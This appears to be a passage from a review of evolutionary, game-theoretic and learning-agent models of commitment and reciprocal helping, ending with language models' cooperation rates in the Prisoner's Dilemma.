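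Weak Commitment even did worse than a strategy of helping everyone and choosing partners at random. One possible reason is that its followers return to whoever has helped them. An agent that has helped three others may face three requests at once, while agents that have not yet had a chance to help receive none. Choosing partners at random would spread requests more evenly.

Another possible cause is how these agents treat strangers. If agent A has no history with B, it acts as though B had already helped it once, which is just enough to reach Weak Commitment's threshold. Back and Flache don't specify whether this imaginary favour still counts afterwards. If it doesn't, A will help B once and then refuse until B has helped in return. B will keep asking A, its only helper so far, while A has no particular reason to ask B. The two could be stuck like this for a long time, even though each is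 willing to help the other. If the favour does still count, Weak Commitment never makes an agent refuse when it could help, so the cause must lie elsewhere. Most refusals between committed agents were due to inability to help, which fits better with the favour still counting.

Strong Commitment succeeded, but it doesn't fit the idea of a readiness to help provided that the partner helps in return. Once a Strong Commitment agent has helped someone, that favour alone keeps its utility of helping the same agent again at or above the threshold. It will therefore continue to help a partner that has never helped in return.

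An agent using Strong Commitment may even prefer a partner who has never helped it. If A has done six favours for D and received none, and has done two for B and received two, the weights give A a utility of 6 for D and 4 for B. A therefore helps D if both ask at once. This will be uncommon, since ties with cooperative partners grow faster. Under Strong Commitment, helping A raises B's priority, but A doesn't require it before helping B. This goes further than bonding, which requires a partner to help at least at the beginning.

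The version that gave double weight to the agent's own favours did best. Back and Flache conclude that strategies generally do better when they take the agent's own past behaviour into account, but Objective Fairness does this too and came last. Each favour A has done for B makes A less inclined to help B under Objective Fairness and more inclined under Strong Commitment. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that agents in this environment do better by concentrating on partners they have already helped. There is much less support for a readiness to cooperate that depends on the partner's help, because the version of Commitment closest to this was one of the least successful strategies.

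### Strategies that mutate

The defectors in these contests never helped anyone, so they gave Commitment agents no reason to become attached to them. A cleverer cheat would help a few times, wait for its partner to become attached, and then stop. Neither version of Commitment has any defence against this, since neither counts refusals. Back and Flache saw this as a limitation of their study. Another was that new strategies could not arise during a run.

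They addressed both points in their next study, which they first presented as *Why Do We Like To Stay with Our Friends?* (Back and Flache, 2007) and published as a journal article in 2008. A section of the American Sociological Association later named it the best article by a faculty member between 2007 and 2010, according to the University of Groningen's *Best article award for István Back and Andreas Flache* (2011). This time strategies could mutate at random, so cheats that exploited the tolerance of committed agents could appear without anyone designing them.

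No strategy remained stable. *Why Do We Like To Stay with Our Friends?* describes populations that alternated between cooperative and opportunistic states, each lasting for a while. A possible explanation is that when nearly everyone is committed, an agent that gives slightly less help than it receives does well, so its strategy spreads. As such agents become common, each has fewer generous partners to exploit, and a few committed agents who find each other may then start to do better than the rest.

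Back and Flache also used statistics to compare the strategies that arose in these populations. The more a strategy inclined an agent towards interpersonal commitment, the more viable it was, and this had a larger effect than fairness did. The result improves on the 2006 contests because it doesn't depend on seven strategies that the researchers had picked. It is also a more modest claim, since a tendency that helps strategies on average can still fail to protect a particular population from being taken over by cheats.

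The definition of commitment is again loose, because it rests on choosing partners by the length of the relationship. A long relationship can be unbalanced, as when a Strong Commitment agent has a defector for a partner. Other researchers would find it difficult to rerun the model to check how much depends on this definition, because a public catalogue of simulation models lists a description and pseudocode for Back and Flache's 2008 model, but no program code.

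### Do people behave like the committed agents?

Back also tested his ideas on people in his doctoral dissertation, *Commitment and Evolution*. Buskens (2008), reviewing the dissertation, describes two experiments in which participants faced situations similar to those in the simulations. In the first, they tended to stay with an earlier partner even after Back controlled for how successful the relationship had been and what they could still expect from it. This makes it harder to argue that they stayed only because the partner had been useful or was likely to be useful again.

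Participants in the experiment became less committed as uncertainty increased. Back's simulations had suggested otherwise, since agents in them benefited more from commitment when they were more likely to run into trouble. The result also seems to conflict with the findings of Kollock and of Yamagishi and his colleagues, whose participants were more likely to stay with a partner under uncertainty.

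Back therefore ran a second experiment that separated uncertainty about whether a partner was willing to help from uncertainty about whether the partner was able to. People showed little commitment when there was little uncertainty of either kind, but they were not most committed when there was a lot of both. The two kinds plausibly have different effects because a partner who has proved honest is worth keeping when strangers may be dishonest, whereas staying with one partner offers less protection when any partner may be unable to help, and it would be wise to have several. Back's own simulations are consistent with this, since agents did well to keep looking for new partners while continuing to help the ones they had.

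Buskens liked the work's originality but pointed out that Back had changed so many features of the usual experiments at once that it was difficult to tell which of them was responsible for an unexpected result. Buskens also wondered whether the findings required an evolutionary explanation. People may keep buying bread from an ageing baker, although there is a better one round the corner, because they would feel bad about deserting him, and that feeling explains their behaviour well enough. Back's theory is about why people have such feelings, which an experiment on present-day behaviour can't easily settle.

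### Refusing to give up a reciprocal strategy

In *Social Consequences of Commitment*, the economist Alan Isaac (2006) defined commitment differently, as an unwillingness to give up a reciprocal strategy even when others seem to be doing better with a different one. He gave the example of firms that have promised to enforce certain software patents only against firms that attack them first. A firm might profit in the short term by breaking such a promise, but the industry may be better off if firms keep it.

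Isaac used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player has a fixed place on a grid and plays four moves against each of its four neighbours. The player then copies the strategy that earned the most among the five of them. The game starts with eight strategies, including Tit for Tat and constant defection. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, Tit for Tat often takes over the grid. When Isaac paired players at random in each round, all the survivors after ten rounds were defecting on every move. Keeping the same partners therefore made a great difference here too, although these players could not choose theirs.

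Reciprocity can spread from a pair of neighbouring Tit for Tat players surrounded by defectors. Each of the two earns 4R = 12 from the other and S + 3P = 3 from each of three defectors, for a total of 21. A defector next to one of them earns T + 3P = 8 from that player and 4P = 4 from each of its other three neighbours, for a total of 20. Because its Tit for Tat neighbour earned more, the defector switches to Tit for Tat.

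Isaac then raised P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 1 to 1.8. A pair of Tit for Tat players now earn 28.2 each and the neighbouring defector earns 32, so the pair switch to defection. A block of four Tit for Tat players can still spread, because each has two cooperative neighbours and earns 34.8. But small groups usually switch to defection before they can form such a block, and defection typically takes over.

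Isaac then introduced commitment. Each player that started with Tit for Tat had a 0.2 probability of being committed, meaning that it would never switch strategies. This was enough to reverse the usual outcome, and the grid developed much as it had when P was 1. Committed players give others time to form larger groups around them.

A committed player with four defecting neighbours earns 21.6 per round by holding out and would earn 28.8 by defecting. But if Tit for Tat eventually spreads to the whole grid, every player earns 48, including those that held out. Isaac found it paradoxical that players who refuse to copy their most successful neighbours may end up better off as a result. He called his evidence illustrative, since he showed typical runs and didn't count how often each outcome occurred. He also warned that commitment can't help if the Tit for Tat players are few and far apart.

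Isaac's committed players are strict scorekeepers in one respect, because they play Tit for Tat and so answer every defection with another. They are committed to a rule rather than a partner, and would treat a new neighbour exactly as they treated the old one. In this sense, every agent except the defectors in Back and Flache's contests was committed, because none could change its strategy while it lived. An agent can be committed to both a rule and a partner if it always helps B when B is in need, even when it sees that scorekeepers are doing better. It can also be loyal to B for years without being committed to a rule, and then adopt a more profitable strategy that leaves B without help.

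## Agreements, signals and reputation: making commitment credible, 2012 to 2025

A may help B for years and still leave when something better turns up. In good times, it is hard for B to tell a loyal partner from one who would leave, so B may keep helping a partner who is about to go or drop a loyal one out of needless suspicion. Several evolutionary models published between 2012 and 2025 examine how A could make its intentions believable.

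### How doubt ends a relationship

In *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, Quillien (2020) showed that doubt can destroy a relationship even if neither partner could gain by exploiting the other. In his model, two agents decide simultaneously whether to stay together or leave. An agent that leaves gets w, the value of its outside option. If both stay, each gets v, its own value for the relationship, a random number between 0 and 1 that usually differs between the two. An agent that stays while the other leaves gets nothing. Both know w, but each knows only its own v. Quillien uses "commitment" for an intention to stay, which is less than a readiness to help, although it is hard to help a partner after leaving.

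Suppose w is 0.3. If A were certain that B would stay, A would stay whenever its own v was above 0.3. But B will leave if its own v is below 0.3, so the probability that B stays is at most 0.7, and A should stay only if its v is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The same reasoning applies to B, which lowers the probability that B stays to 0.57 and raises A's threshold to 0.53. The next two steps raise the threshold to 0.63 and then 0.81, after which no value of v is high enough. Both agents always leave, although in 49% of pairs both would have been better off if both had stayed.

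The thresholds stop rising only if some threshold x is the best reply to itself, which means that

x = w/(1 − x).

This equation has a solution only if w is no more than 1/4. When w is 0.2, the thresholds settle at about 0.28. The agents don't have to reason about each other's minds to get there, because natural selection moves inherited thresholds in the same direction. A population in which everyone always leaves is also stable, as long as the outside option has some value, however small.

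In many earlier simulations, cooperators could protect themselves from defectors by leaving. Quillien's model has no defectors, and better outside options make everyone worse off because they make partners less reliable. By his formulas, an agent's average payoff falls from about 0.45 when w is 0.1 to 0.39 when w is 0.2.

### Gifts as evidence of staying

Quillien then let each agent send the other a gift, which lowered the sender's payoff by c, before deciding whether to stay. An agent that plans to leave gets w whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by impressing the partner and would only lose c. Natural selection therefore works against gifts from agents that plan to leave.

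A gift can still be ambiguous. When only B has sent one, A doesn't know whether B will stay anyway or has now changed its mind. Quillien found that gift-giving is stable only under two conventions, both of which remove this ambiguity. The table compares them, with examples for w = 0.3 and c = 0.05.

| | Conditional commitment | Unconditional commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What a gift means | "I will stay if you have sent a gift too" | "I will stay whether or not you have sent one" |
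| When it can be stable | w < 1 − 2√c | w < (1 − c)/2 |
| Who sends a gift in the example | Agents with v above 0.38 (62%) | Agents with v above 0.67 (33%) |
| Pairs that stay together in the example | 38% | 35% |

Without gifts, no pair would stay together at this value of w. Under the conditional convention, an agent gets its money's worth only if the partner sends a gift as well. If x is again the threshold that everyone uses, sending one pays when

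v > w + c/(1 − x).

The cost c therefore matters more when few others send gifts, and if it is too high, doubt spreads as before. Under the unconditional convention, an agent gives up the safety of its outside option to persuade partners who would otherwise have left. This works at higher values of c, but not if the outside option is very good. By Quillien's two conditions, the conditional convention works with better outside options than the unconditional one when c is below about 0.07, and the reverse is true when c is higher.

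In simulations with 300 agents over 25,000 generations, gift-giving could evolve in populations that started out never sending gifts and always leaving. Gifts that reduced the sender's payoff only slightly mostly led to the conditional convention, and those that reduced it a lot mostly led to the unconditional one. Quillien also tested free messages. These helped populations escape the state in which everyone leaves, but when w was above 1/4 the improvement didn't last. Agents that intend to leave lose nothing by sending a free message, so the message eventually stops distinguishing them from agents that intend to stay.

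In the model, it makes no difference whether the gift benefits its receiver, and burning money would work equally well. Quillien suggests that people use generosity instead because they pay more attention to things that benefit them and have an interest in keeping their partners healthy. This may explain the token gifts that committed pairs exchanged in Lawler and Yoon's experiments, though those gifts may also have expressed affection.

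The gift reveals how much an agent values the relationship, but the model draws this value at random, so it does not explain why A values B. The model also covers only a single decision, though Quillien notes that temptations to leave can recur and that partners may need to send new signals periodically. Even "conditional" commitment depends on the partner's gift only at the beginning. That makes it more like bonding than strict reciprocity, but the agents never face a partner who has fallen behind on favours.

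### Agreements with a penalty

A can also make a promise and accept a penalty for breaking it. In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) studied such prior agreements, which are explicit deals to cooperate that agents make before they interact. Each deal creates a social commitment, an obligation that one agent owes another. They asked whether these agreements could support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma that two agents play only once, without knowing each other's past. They contrasted this with models that rely on long relationships, such as those of de Vos and colleagues and of Back and Flache.

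They compared four strategies:

- A proposer asks the other player to agree to cooperate, and pays a small cost, e, for arranging the deal. If the other player refuses, they don't play.
- A cooperator accepts any deal and always cooperates, but never proposes one.
- A defector refuses all deals and always defects.
- A fake committer accepts deals and then defects.

An agent that breaks a deal pays its partner a penalty, f. The average payoffs below use the usual values T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with e = 0.05 and f = 4.

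| Payoff to | Against a proposer | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a fake committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them pays the 0.05 for the deal, so each pays 0.025 on average. A proposer that meets a fake committer pays 0.05, gets the sucker's payoff of −1 and receives 4 in compensation, for a total of 2.95. The fake committer gets 2 from defecting and pays 4 in compensation, for a total of −2.

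If all four strategies are equally common, proposers average about 1.21, defectors 0.5, and cooperators and fake committers 0. But if the fake committers disappear and the other three are equally common, defectors average 0.67 and proposers 0.63, because a defector earns 2 from each cooperator it meets. If the cooperators disappear too, and the population is split evenly between proposers and defectors, proposers average 0.46 and defectors 0.

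Han and colleagues worked out when a single proposer in a large population of defectors or fake committers has a better than random chance of taking over, and when this is also more likely than the reverse. Against defectors, the arrangement must be cheap enough:

e < 2R/5.

Against fake committers, f must be greater than both

(T − R − S)/2 + 3e/4 and (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5e/6.

With the payoffs above, e must be below 0.4 and f above about 1.04. One population had 100 agents, who tended to copy more successful ones, and values of e and f that easily met these conditions. It consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time, entirely of defectors 19% of the time, and entirely of cooperators or entirely of fake committers 2% of the time each.

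Proposers don't last indefinitely because cooperators exploit them slightly, benefiting from deals without ever giving up any payoff to arrange one. Cooperators can therefore replace proposers by chance, and they then have no protection when a defector appears.

With a penalty of 4, a proposer earns about three times as much from a fake committer as from an honest partner, so a real agent might look for partners who were likely to break the agreement. The main result doesn't depend on this, because a penalty of 1.5 would also satisfy the conditions and leave the proposer with only 0.45 from a fake committer. Han and colleagues regard compensation as an important advantage over ordinary costly punishment, in which the punisher gives up some payoff to harm a defector and gets nothing back. They call a penalty that both sides accepted beforehand "justified".

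### Reputation instead of enforcement

This model assumes that a defector always pays what it owes. Han later returned to that assumption with Marcus Krellner in *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025). They point out that a defector will be reluctant to pay, and that making it pay may require a powerful authority. Many promises, such as one to meet for coffee, are also too trivial for a court. They therefore examined whether public promises could work if the only consequence of breaking one was a bad reputation.

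In their model, 100 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner *b* points. Before playing, the two can make a joint commitment, a mutual promise to cooperate that counts only if both are willing, and each then loses *a* points. The other agents watch and give a good reputation to anyone who cooperates after a joint commitment and a bad one to anyone who defects after one. They ignore whatever happens without a commitment.

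Krellner and Han combined three rules for making promises (never, always, or only with a partner who seems trustworthy) with three rules for cooperating (never, always, or only after a joint promise). Of the nine resulting strategies, they were most interested in the "upholder", in which an agent promises only if its partner seems trustworthy and cooperates only after a joint promise.

Suppose b is 5.5 and a is 1. Two upholders who trust each other gain 5.5 − 1 − 1 = 3.5 each. If an upholder trusts a faker, the faker gains 4.5 and the upholder loses 2, but nearly everyone will then distrust the faker. If each observer has a 1% chance of misperceiving what it sees, an upholder will trust a known faker about once in a hundred meetings. The faker then gains an average of about 0.04 per meeting with an upholder, while an upholder gains about 3.4 per meeting with another upholder.

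Krellner and Han varied the benefit, the cost of promising, the observers' error rate, the rate of mutation and the strength of agents' tendency to copy the successful. The simulations started with populations in which nobody promised or cooperated. In their standard setting, the rate of cooperation was above 70% almost everywhere that

b − 1 > a.

This is the condition for two honest partners to gain from a promise. More frequent errors, rarer mutations and weaker copying reduced cooperation but didn't eliminate it.

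Upholders were the most common strategy at b = 5.5, but some agents that were more trusting survived alongside them. An upholder sometimes refuses an honest partner because of an observer's error, and an agent that promises to everybody avoids this loss. When trusting agents become common, they attract fakers, which makes caution worthwhile again. At b = 9.5, trusting agents and fakers were both more common, and cooperation declined somewhat. Krellner and Han suggest that extra spending on promises, as at an extravagant wedding, might be useful when the benefits are large, but their agents couldn't choose how much to spend.

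Krellner and Han's model also deals with a difficulty in ordinary reputation systems. Suppose A refuses to cooperate with C because A thinks C is a cheat. An observer who thinks well of C may conclude that A is the cheat. In the model, A can decline to make a promise to C without damaging its own reputation.

Krellner and Han propose that the same mechanism could support a promise between friends, spouses or allied states to help each other in time of need, when neither yet knows who will need it. This resembles a help exchange, except that in a help exchange an honest partner may be in distress and unable to help. Observers who couldn't recognise distress would all mistake that partner's refusal for cheating. In their simulations, by contrast, each observer made mistakes independently, so any one mistake affected few opinions. An agent whom nobody trusts might never get to make another promise,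 a problem that Krellner and Han acknowledge.

### When agents may decline to play

Both models penalise agents that defect after promising, but people can also withdraw after promising. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) gives agents this option. If either player exits, both receive a fixed payoff that is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Agents can make a joint promise beforehand, which slightly reduces each agent's payoff, and can behave differently depending on whether they have made one. This gives 18 strategies.

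The exit option made agents slightly more willing to promise, except when the exit payoff was very high, but it did not make them cooperate. Cooperation fell to almost nothing as soon as promising had even a small cost, and more agents left the game as the exit payoff rose. The promise didn't change the payoffs, so defecting still earned more than cooperating, and leaving was safer than either.

This seems to contradict the simulations in which cooperators benefited from being able to leave. In those simulations, an agent that left a defector could return to a partner who had treated it well. Song and Han's agents play once and have no such history, so they can avoid a bad partner only by giving up the chance of a good one.

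Song and Han then added an institution that rewards agents for keeping their promises. Under the strict rule, only agents that cooperate after a joint promise receive the reward. Under the flexible rule, agents that promise and then exit also receive it. Suppose the exit payoff is 0.5, promising reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1, and the reward is 0.5. An agent that exits without promising gets 0.5. An agent that promises and then exits gets 0.4 under the strict rule and 0.9 under the flexible rule, so the flexible rule gives agents an incentive to make promises they don't intend to act on.

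Song and Han varied the reward, the exit payoff and the points an agent loses by promising. With an exit payoff of 0.1, cooperation became widespread under the strict rule when the reward reached about 0.75. A reward above 1 would have removed the temptation to defect, since defection earns 1 point more than cooperation. The strict rule generally produced more cooperation than the flexible rule, which was more favourable to agents that promised and then left.

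The flexible rule could still produce a higher total payoff for the population when exit was valuable and the reward was 0.5 or less. In those conditions, agents were sometimes better off leaving than continuing to play. Higher costs of promising shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not always mean that agents are doing well, particularly if they have good alternatives.

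### Could penalties replace the disposition?

Arguably, B doesn't need to know whether A is ready to help, as long as A would lose more by refusing than by helping. In the example from Han and colleagues, an agent that has made a deal with a cooperator gets 1 by keeping its word and −2 by breaking it, so even a completely selfish agent would keep its word. In a help exchange, a large enough penalty could work like one of Becker's side bets and make A help even if it didn't care about B. Designers can also give learning programs ways to bind themselves without necessarily making them readier to help.

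The evolutionary models support this argument less than they might seem to. Their agents don't calculate whether to keep a promise. A proposer always cooperates once it has a deal, and a fake committer always defects, even though it loses heavily by doing so against proposers. Penalties matter because agents copy strategies that do well. If the penalties disappeared, existing proposers would still keep their deals, and cooperation would decline only as others began to copy the fake committers. The models therefore describe how incentives could favour a disposition to keep agreements, but this disposition applies equally to long-term partners and strangers who make a deal.

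Enforcement is also often unavailable. Michael discusses Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to release his hostage but fears that the hostage will testify. A contract would be useless because only the courts the kidnapper wants to avoid could enforce it. The hostage could instead confess to a crime of his own and give the kidnapper the evidence. The lack of a contract therefore doesn't prove that a disposition is necessary, because people can change their incentives in other ways. A more ordinary way is to make a public promise that puts the promiser's reputation at risk.

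These alternatives are least useful for small, private favours. If nobody else knows whether A listened to B's troubles late at night, A's reputation isn't at stake. Few friends hold evidence of each other's crimes. Formal deals would also be too much trouble for two neighbours who help each other several times a week, because negotiating every favour would use up much of the benefit. In the model of Han and colleagues, the cost of arranging a deal must be less than 40% of what each side gains from cooperating once. A standing readiness to help saves the neighbours from negotiating but leaves them less protected.

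The penalty could come from A's own feelings. Han and colleagues, following Randolph Nesse, list four reasons to believe a promise: keeping it may already be in the promiser's interest, a third party may enforce it, the promiser's reputation may depend on it, or the promiser may have an emotional motive. They allow the penalty to represent emotional suffering, but guilt doesn't compensate the partner. If A feels guilty and pays B nothing, the penalty that proposers need to meet the same conditions rises from about 1.04 to 3.1. Guilt would have to be quite strong to replace an enforceable payment, and the model doesn't explain why A would feel it.

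Michael discusses two explanations for why people might want to help others. Helping may have evolved because it brings later favours or a better reputation. Alternatively, our ancestors may have depended on one another so much that each benefited from caring about the others' welfare. These explanations are compatible, but only the second readily explains why people sometimes help in ways that the recipient doesn't want or know about. Such help is unlikely to earn much gratitude, and no agreement requires it.

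Agreements and reputation do not settle whether agents apply reciprocity to every favour. In the models with promises, cooperation depends on a new agreement at each meeting. This protects an agent on every occasion, as strict reciprocity does, but without keeping track of past favours. If B has been unlucky three times and asks A for help again, the terms of an agreement could require A to help or allow A to refuse, but they would not show what A would do without an agreement.

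### How people judge a partner's readiness

People often feel committed without having made any agreement. Michael gives the example of two colleagues, Polly and Pam, who have a habit of smoking and talking together on a balcony during their afternoon break. One day Pam waits and Polly doesn't come. Polly has broken no promise, but she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation, especially if they have been meeting for years rather than weeks, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

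Michael and two colleagues tested these intuitions in experiments published in 2019. Participants imagined being in Pam's position and said how annoyed they would be and whether Polly should apologise. Both the length of the shared history and the amount of effort affected their answers, as the researchers had expected.

These results suggest that people treat commitment as a matter of degree, and that it can grow without anyone intending to create it. That is hard to reconcile with models in which an agreement either exists or doesn't. Michael makes a similar objection to the game-theoretic account in general, which is designed for deliberate acts that change an agent's incentives, whereas Polly never went to the balcony to convince Pam that she would come again.

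Pam's climb is somewhat like Quillien's gifts, since it is a sacrifice that makes it easier to believe she values the meetings. But she may climb the stairs simply because the balcony is at the top. People may treat effort as evidence of commitment even when nobody intended it as a signal.

The experiments are weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a partner's readiness to help. Participants judged an imaginary situation, and someone can be annoyed with Polly without having believed she was reliable, just as one can be annoyed with a friend who is always late. The example also involves company rather than help that requires a sacrifice, and neither woman owes the other a favour. The results do show that people develop expectations from a shared history, which an agent that cared only about explicit terms would ignore.

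Michael defines a sense of commitment as being motivated by a sign that someone else expects a contribution and may be relying on it. This differs from a general readiness to help, because a person may respond to others' expectations yet prefer not to learn of them. Michael cites a 1973 study by Gaertner in which a caller asked people for money to get out of a difficult situation. Political liberals who stayed on the line long enough to hear the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals also tended to hang up sooner. If B judges A only by how A responds to requests, B may overestimate A's readiness to help, because A may also be avoiding requests.

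## Artificial agents with a readiness to help in return, from 2017

A programmer can give an artificial agent a readiness to help in return by writing it as a rule, and anyone who reads the code can then see when the agent will help. An agent can also acquire this disposition through reinforcement learning, if helping increases its reward, or run on a language model that already behaves this way because of its training and instructions. In those two cases, researchers have to infer when the agent will help from its behavior, much as they would with a person.

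### Writing the rule

Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström (2017), in *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, gave each agent a willingness to help, defined as the probability that it accepts a request. In this early model from Mälardalen University in Sweden, willingness depended on the agent's own success. An agent that had dropped more than 70% of its tasks became less willing, and one that had dropped fewer than 30% became more willing. Willingness did not depend on who was asking, so the agents' help was not reciprocal.

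*Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations* (Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, 2018) made an agent's willingness to help also depend on the asker's record of helping. If A has sent B ten requests and B has accepted six, A rates B's helpfulness at 0.6. A also averages this figure over all the agents it has dealt with, to estimate how helpful the population is. When B asks for help, A adjusts its willingness as follows.

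| B's record with A | Others have mostly helped A | Others have mostly refused A |
|---|---|---|
| B accepted more than half of A's requests | A becomes more willing | A becomes more willing |
| B accepted half or fewer | A becomes slightly less willing, and after three bad experiences almost always refuses | A almost always refuses |

The condition in this rule applies throughout the relationship, but it depends on B's refusals and not on how many favours B owes. If B has accepted both of the requests A ever made, B can receive ten favours in a row and keep a perfect record. A scorekeeper would have stopped helping long before the tenth. The Commitment strategy of de Vos and colleagues would also have kept helping, but it would continue even if B began to refuse everything. Under this rule, B would eventually lose its standing, though not quickly, because a partner that has accepted six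 requests can refuse the next five and still count as helpful.

The rule can be unfair to a partner in difficulty. An agent whose battery is too low for a task sets its own willingness to zero, and the agent it turns down counts this like any other refusal.

Frasheri and colleagues ran simulations with 10 and 30 agents, repeating each three times. Some agents started out always willing to help and never inclined to ask, and others the opposite. A single helpful agent among unhelpful ones spent most of its effort on other agents' tasks under the old rule and most of it on its own under the new one. The runs with the new rule lasted three hours instead of one, to give agents time to learn about each other, so the results are not perfectly comparable. A single unhelpful agent among helpful ones completed fewer of the tasks it needed help with once the others had learned to refuse it. With 30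 agents, the others took longer to learn this, and the unhelpful agent did fairly well in the meantime. In one version, where agents responded more strongly to helpful askers, the unhelpful agent became more helpful and did better as a result.

### Learning to choose partners

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) examined whether selfish learners would cooperate if they could choose their partners. Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In every round, each agent chose a partner, who could not refuse. The agents could see only what each agent had done in its most recent game, whoever its opponent had been.

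Each agent kept an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After a game it adjusted the estimate for the action it had taken:

Q ← Q + α(r + 0.99 × Q′ − Q).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, Q′ is the best estimate for the situation that follows, and α determines how far the estimate moves. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current game. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate only if cooperation leads to better situations later, for example because other cooperators choose it as a partner.

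When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random, the agents learned to defect every time. When the agents could choose their partners, they also began by defecting, because they had not yet learned to choose well. After about 2,500 episodes, they were picking agents that had just cooperated and exploiting them. After about 5,000, exploitation declined as the victims learned to retaliate. By 10,000 episodes, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. Most agents ended up with a strategy like Tit for Tat.

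A weakness of this version of Tit for Tat is that punishing a defector makes an agent look like a defector itself, because A responds to what B last did to anyone. Fewer agents then choose the punisher in the next round. During the third phase of learning, the highest rewards went to agents that always cooperated and left the punishing to others. The result also falls short of commitment to a partner, because when deciding whether to cooperate, A could not tell B from C if both had cooperated in their last games.

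In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave 32 learning agents a code that identified each opponent, along with the opponent's last one, five or ten moves. When agents saw only one past move, identifying opponents reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of games, even though an agent can't be loyal to a partner it doesn't recognise. With five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer clearly different from the results without identification.

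Son and colleagues' proposed explanation is that identity makes a defector's task easier. Few agents choose a defector, so it plays mainly against the victim it has picked and only has to learn to exploit that one. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which of them to resist. Longer histories let the cooperator respond to behaviour in general instead. Unlike people in relationships, the agents still had no separate record of how an opponent had treated them, because the histories covered its moves against everyone.

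Son and colleagues also removed the choice of partner and placed the agents on networks, where each met only its neighbours. Defection spread more in dense networks. When they linked pairs of agents at random with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours waits longer before it meets the same one again, so the prospect of future meetings has less influence on how it acts now.

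### Learning when to leave

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies the mathematics of staying with a partner, as distinct from choosing one for a single game. In its game, two cooperators get b each, and two defectors get c each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b + c and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that cooperates therefore always earns c less than it would by defecting. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating, which it adjusts as it learns.

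They compared four rules for what happens after a round. Learning led to universal defection if partners always stayed together, and also if they always separated. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, partners stay together only if both cooperated. For a relationship of at most two rounds, this makes the agents more cooperative on average if

b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the probabilities of cooperating across the population.

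Suppose b is 3 and c is 0.1, and that half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. V is then 0.16. An agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who will cooperate with a probability of 0.5. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such partners are mostly from the more cooperative half, so the probability that its second-round partner cooperates is 0.66. The extra 0.16 is worth 0.48 points, more than the 0.2 points that an agent gives up by cooperating twice. If every agent cooperated half the time, V would be 0 and keeping a partner would bring no advantage. Chance differences in what agents experience while learning can create the necessary variation. In simulations that started with identical agents, a group of cooperators formed when the agents learned in large enough steps.

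A perverse rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. It keeps defectors together and sends everyone else to find new partners. Sorting therefore produces cooperation in this model, without anyone having to value a particular partner. The failure of always staying is also weaker evidence against loyalty than it seems, because the model's agents cannot respond to how a partner has just treated them. Somebody who defects against a permanent partner therefore suffers no retaliation.

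In these models the researchers imposed the rule for staying. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents learn the rule, and the agents discovered both Tit for Tat and Out-for-Tat. In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini removed all prior information about partners. Agents learned to stay unconditionally in their first interactions, and after that to leave defectors and stay with cooperators.

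These learners were lenient at the start, when they knew nothing about the partner, and became strict once they knew something about it. This is almost the reverse of bonding, in which a partner has to prove itself early and can relax later. The result is evidence that a condition on every round can be worth learning, but only for games in which a partner that doesn't cooperate has generally chosen not to, which isn't the case in a help exchange.

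Information about third parties seems to matter a good deal, though agents may need only a little of it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found that learners able to choose their partners could sustain cooperation in populations of various sizes with as few as one observer per game.

### Language models that remember

Language models learn from text in which people describe favours, friendships and betrayals, and developers then train them to be helpful. An agent built on such a model may therefore cooperate before anybody has given it a rule or a reward for doing so. It is harder to establish whether its cooperation depends on the partner.

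*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with several models in two conditions, one with fixed partners and one with shuffled partners.

| Share of decisions to cooperate | Fixed partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama cooperated more with shuffled partners. Gemma's drop of 5 percentage points was the largest among the models, while people cooperated only about half as often when their partners kept changing. The human drop would be expected if people cooperate partly because they will meet the same partner again. Qwen's perfect record is poor evidence of commitment, since Qwen did exactly the same for strangers. Phi's result may mean that fixed pairs got stuck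 in mutual defection and that changing partners let them start cooperating again.

The design of this experiment determined who met whom, so players could not leave their partners. The experiment can therefore show whether cooperation responds to a continuing relationship, but not whether an agent would stay with a partner if it had the choice.

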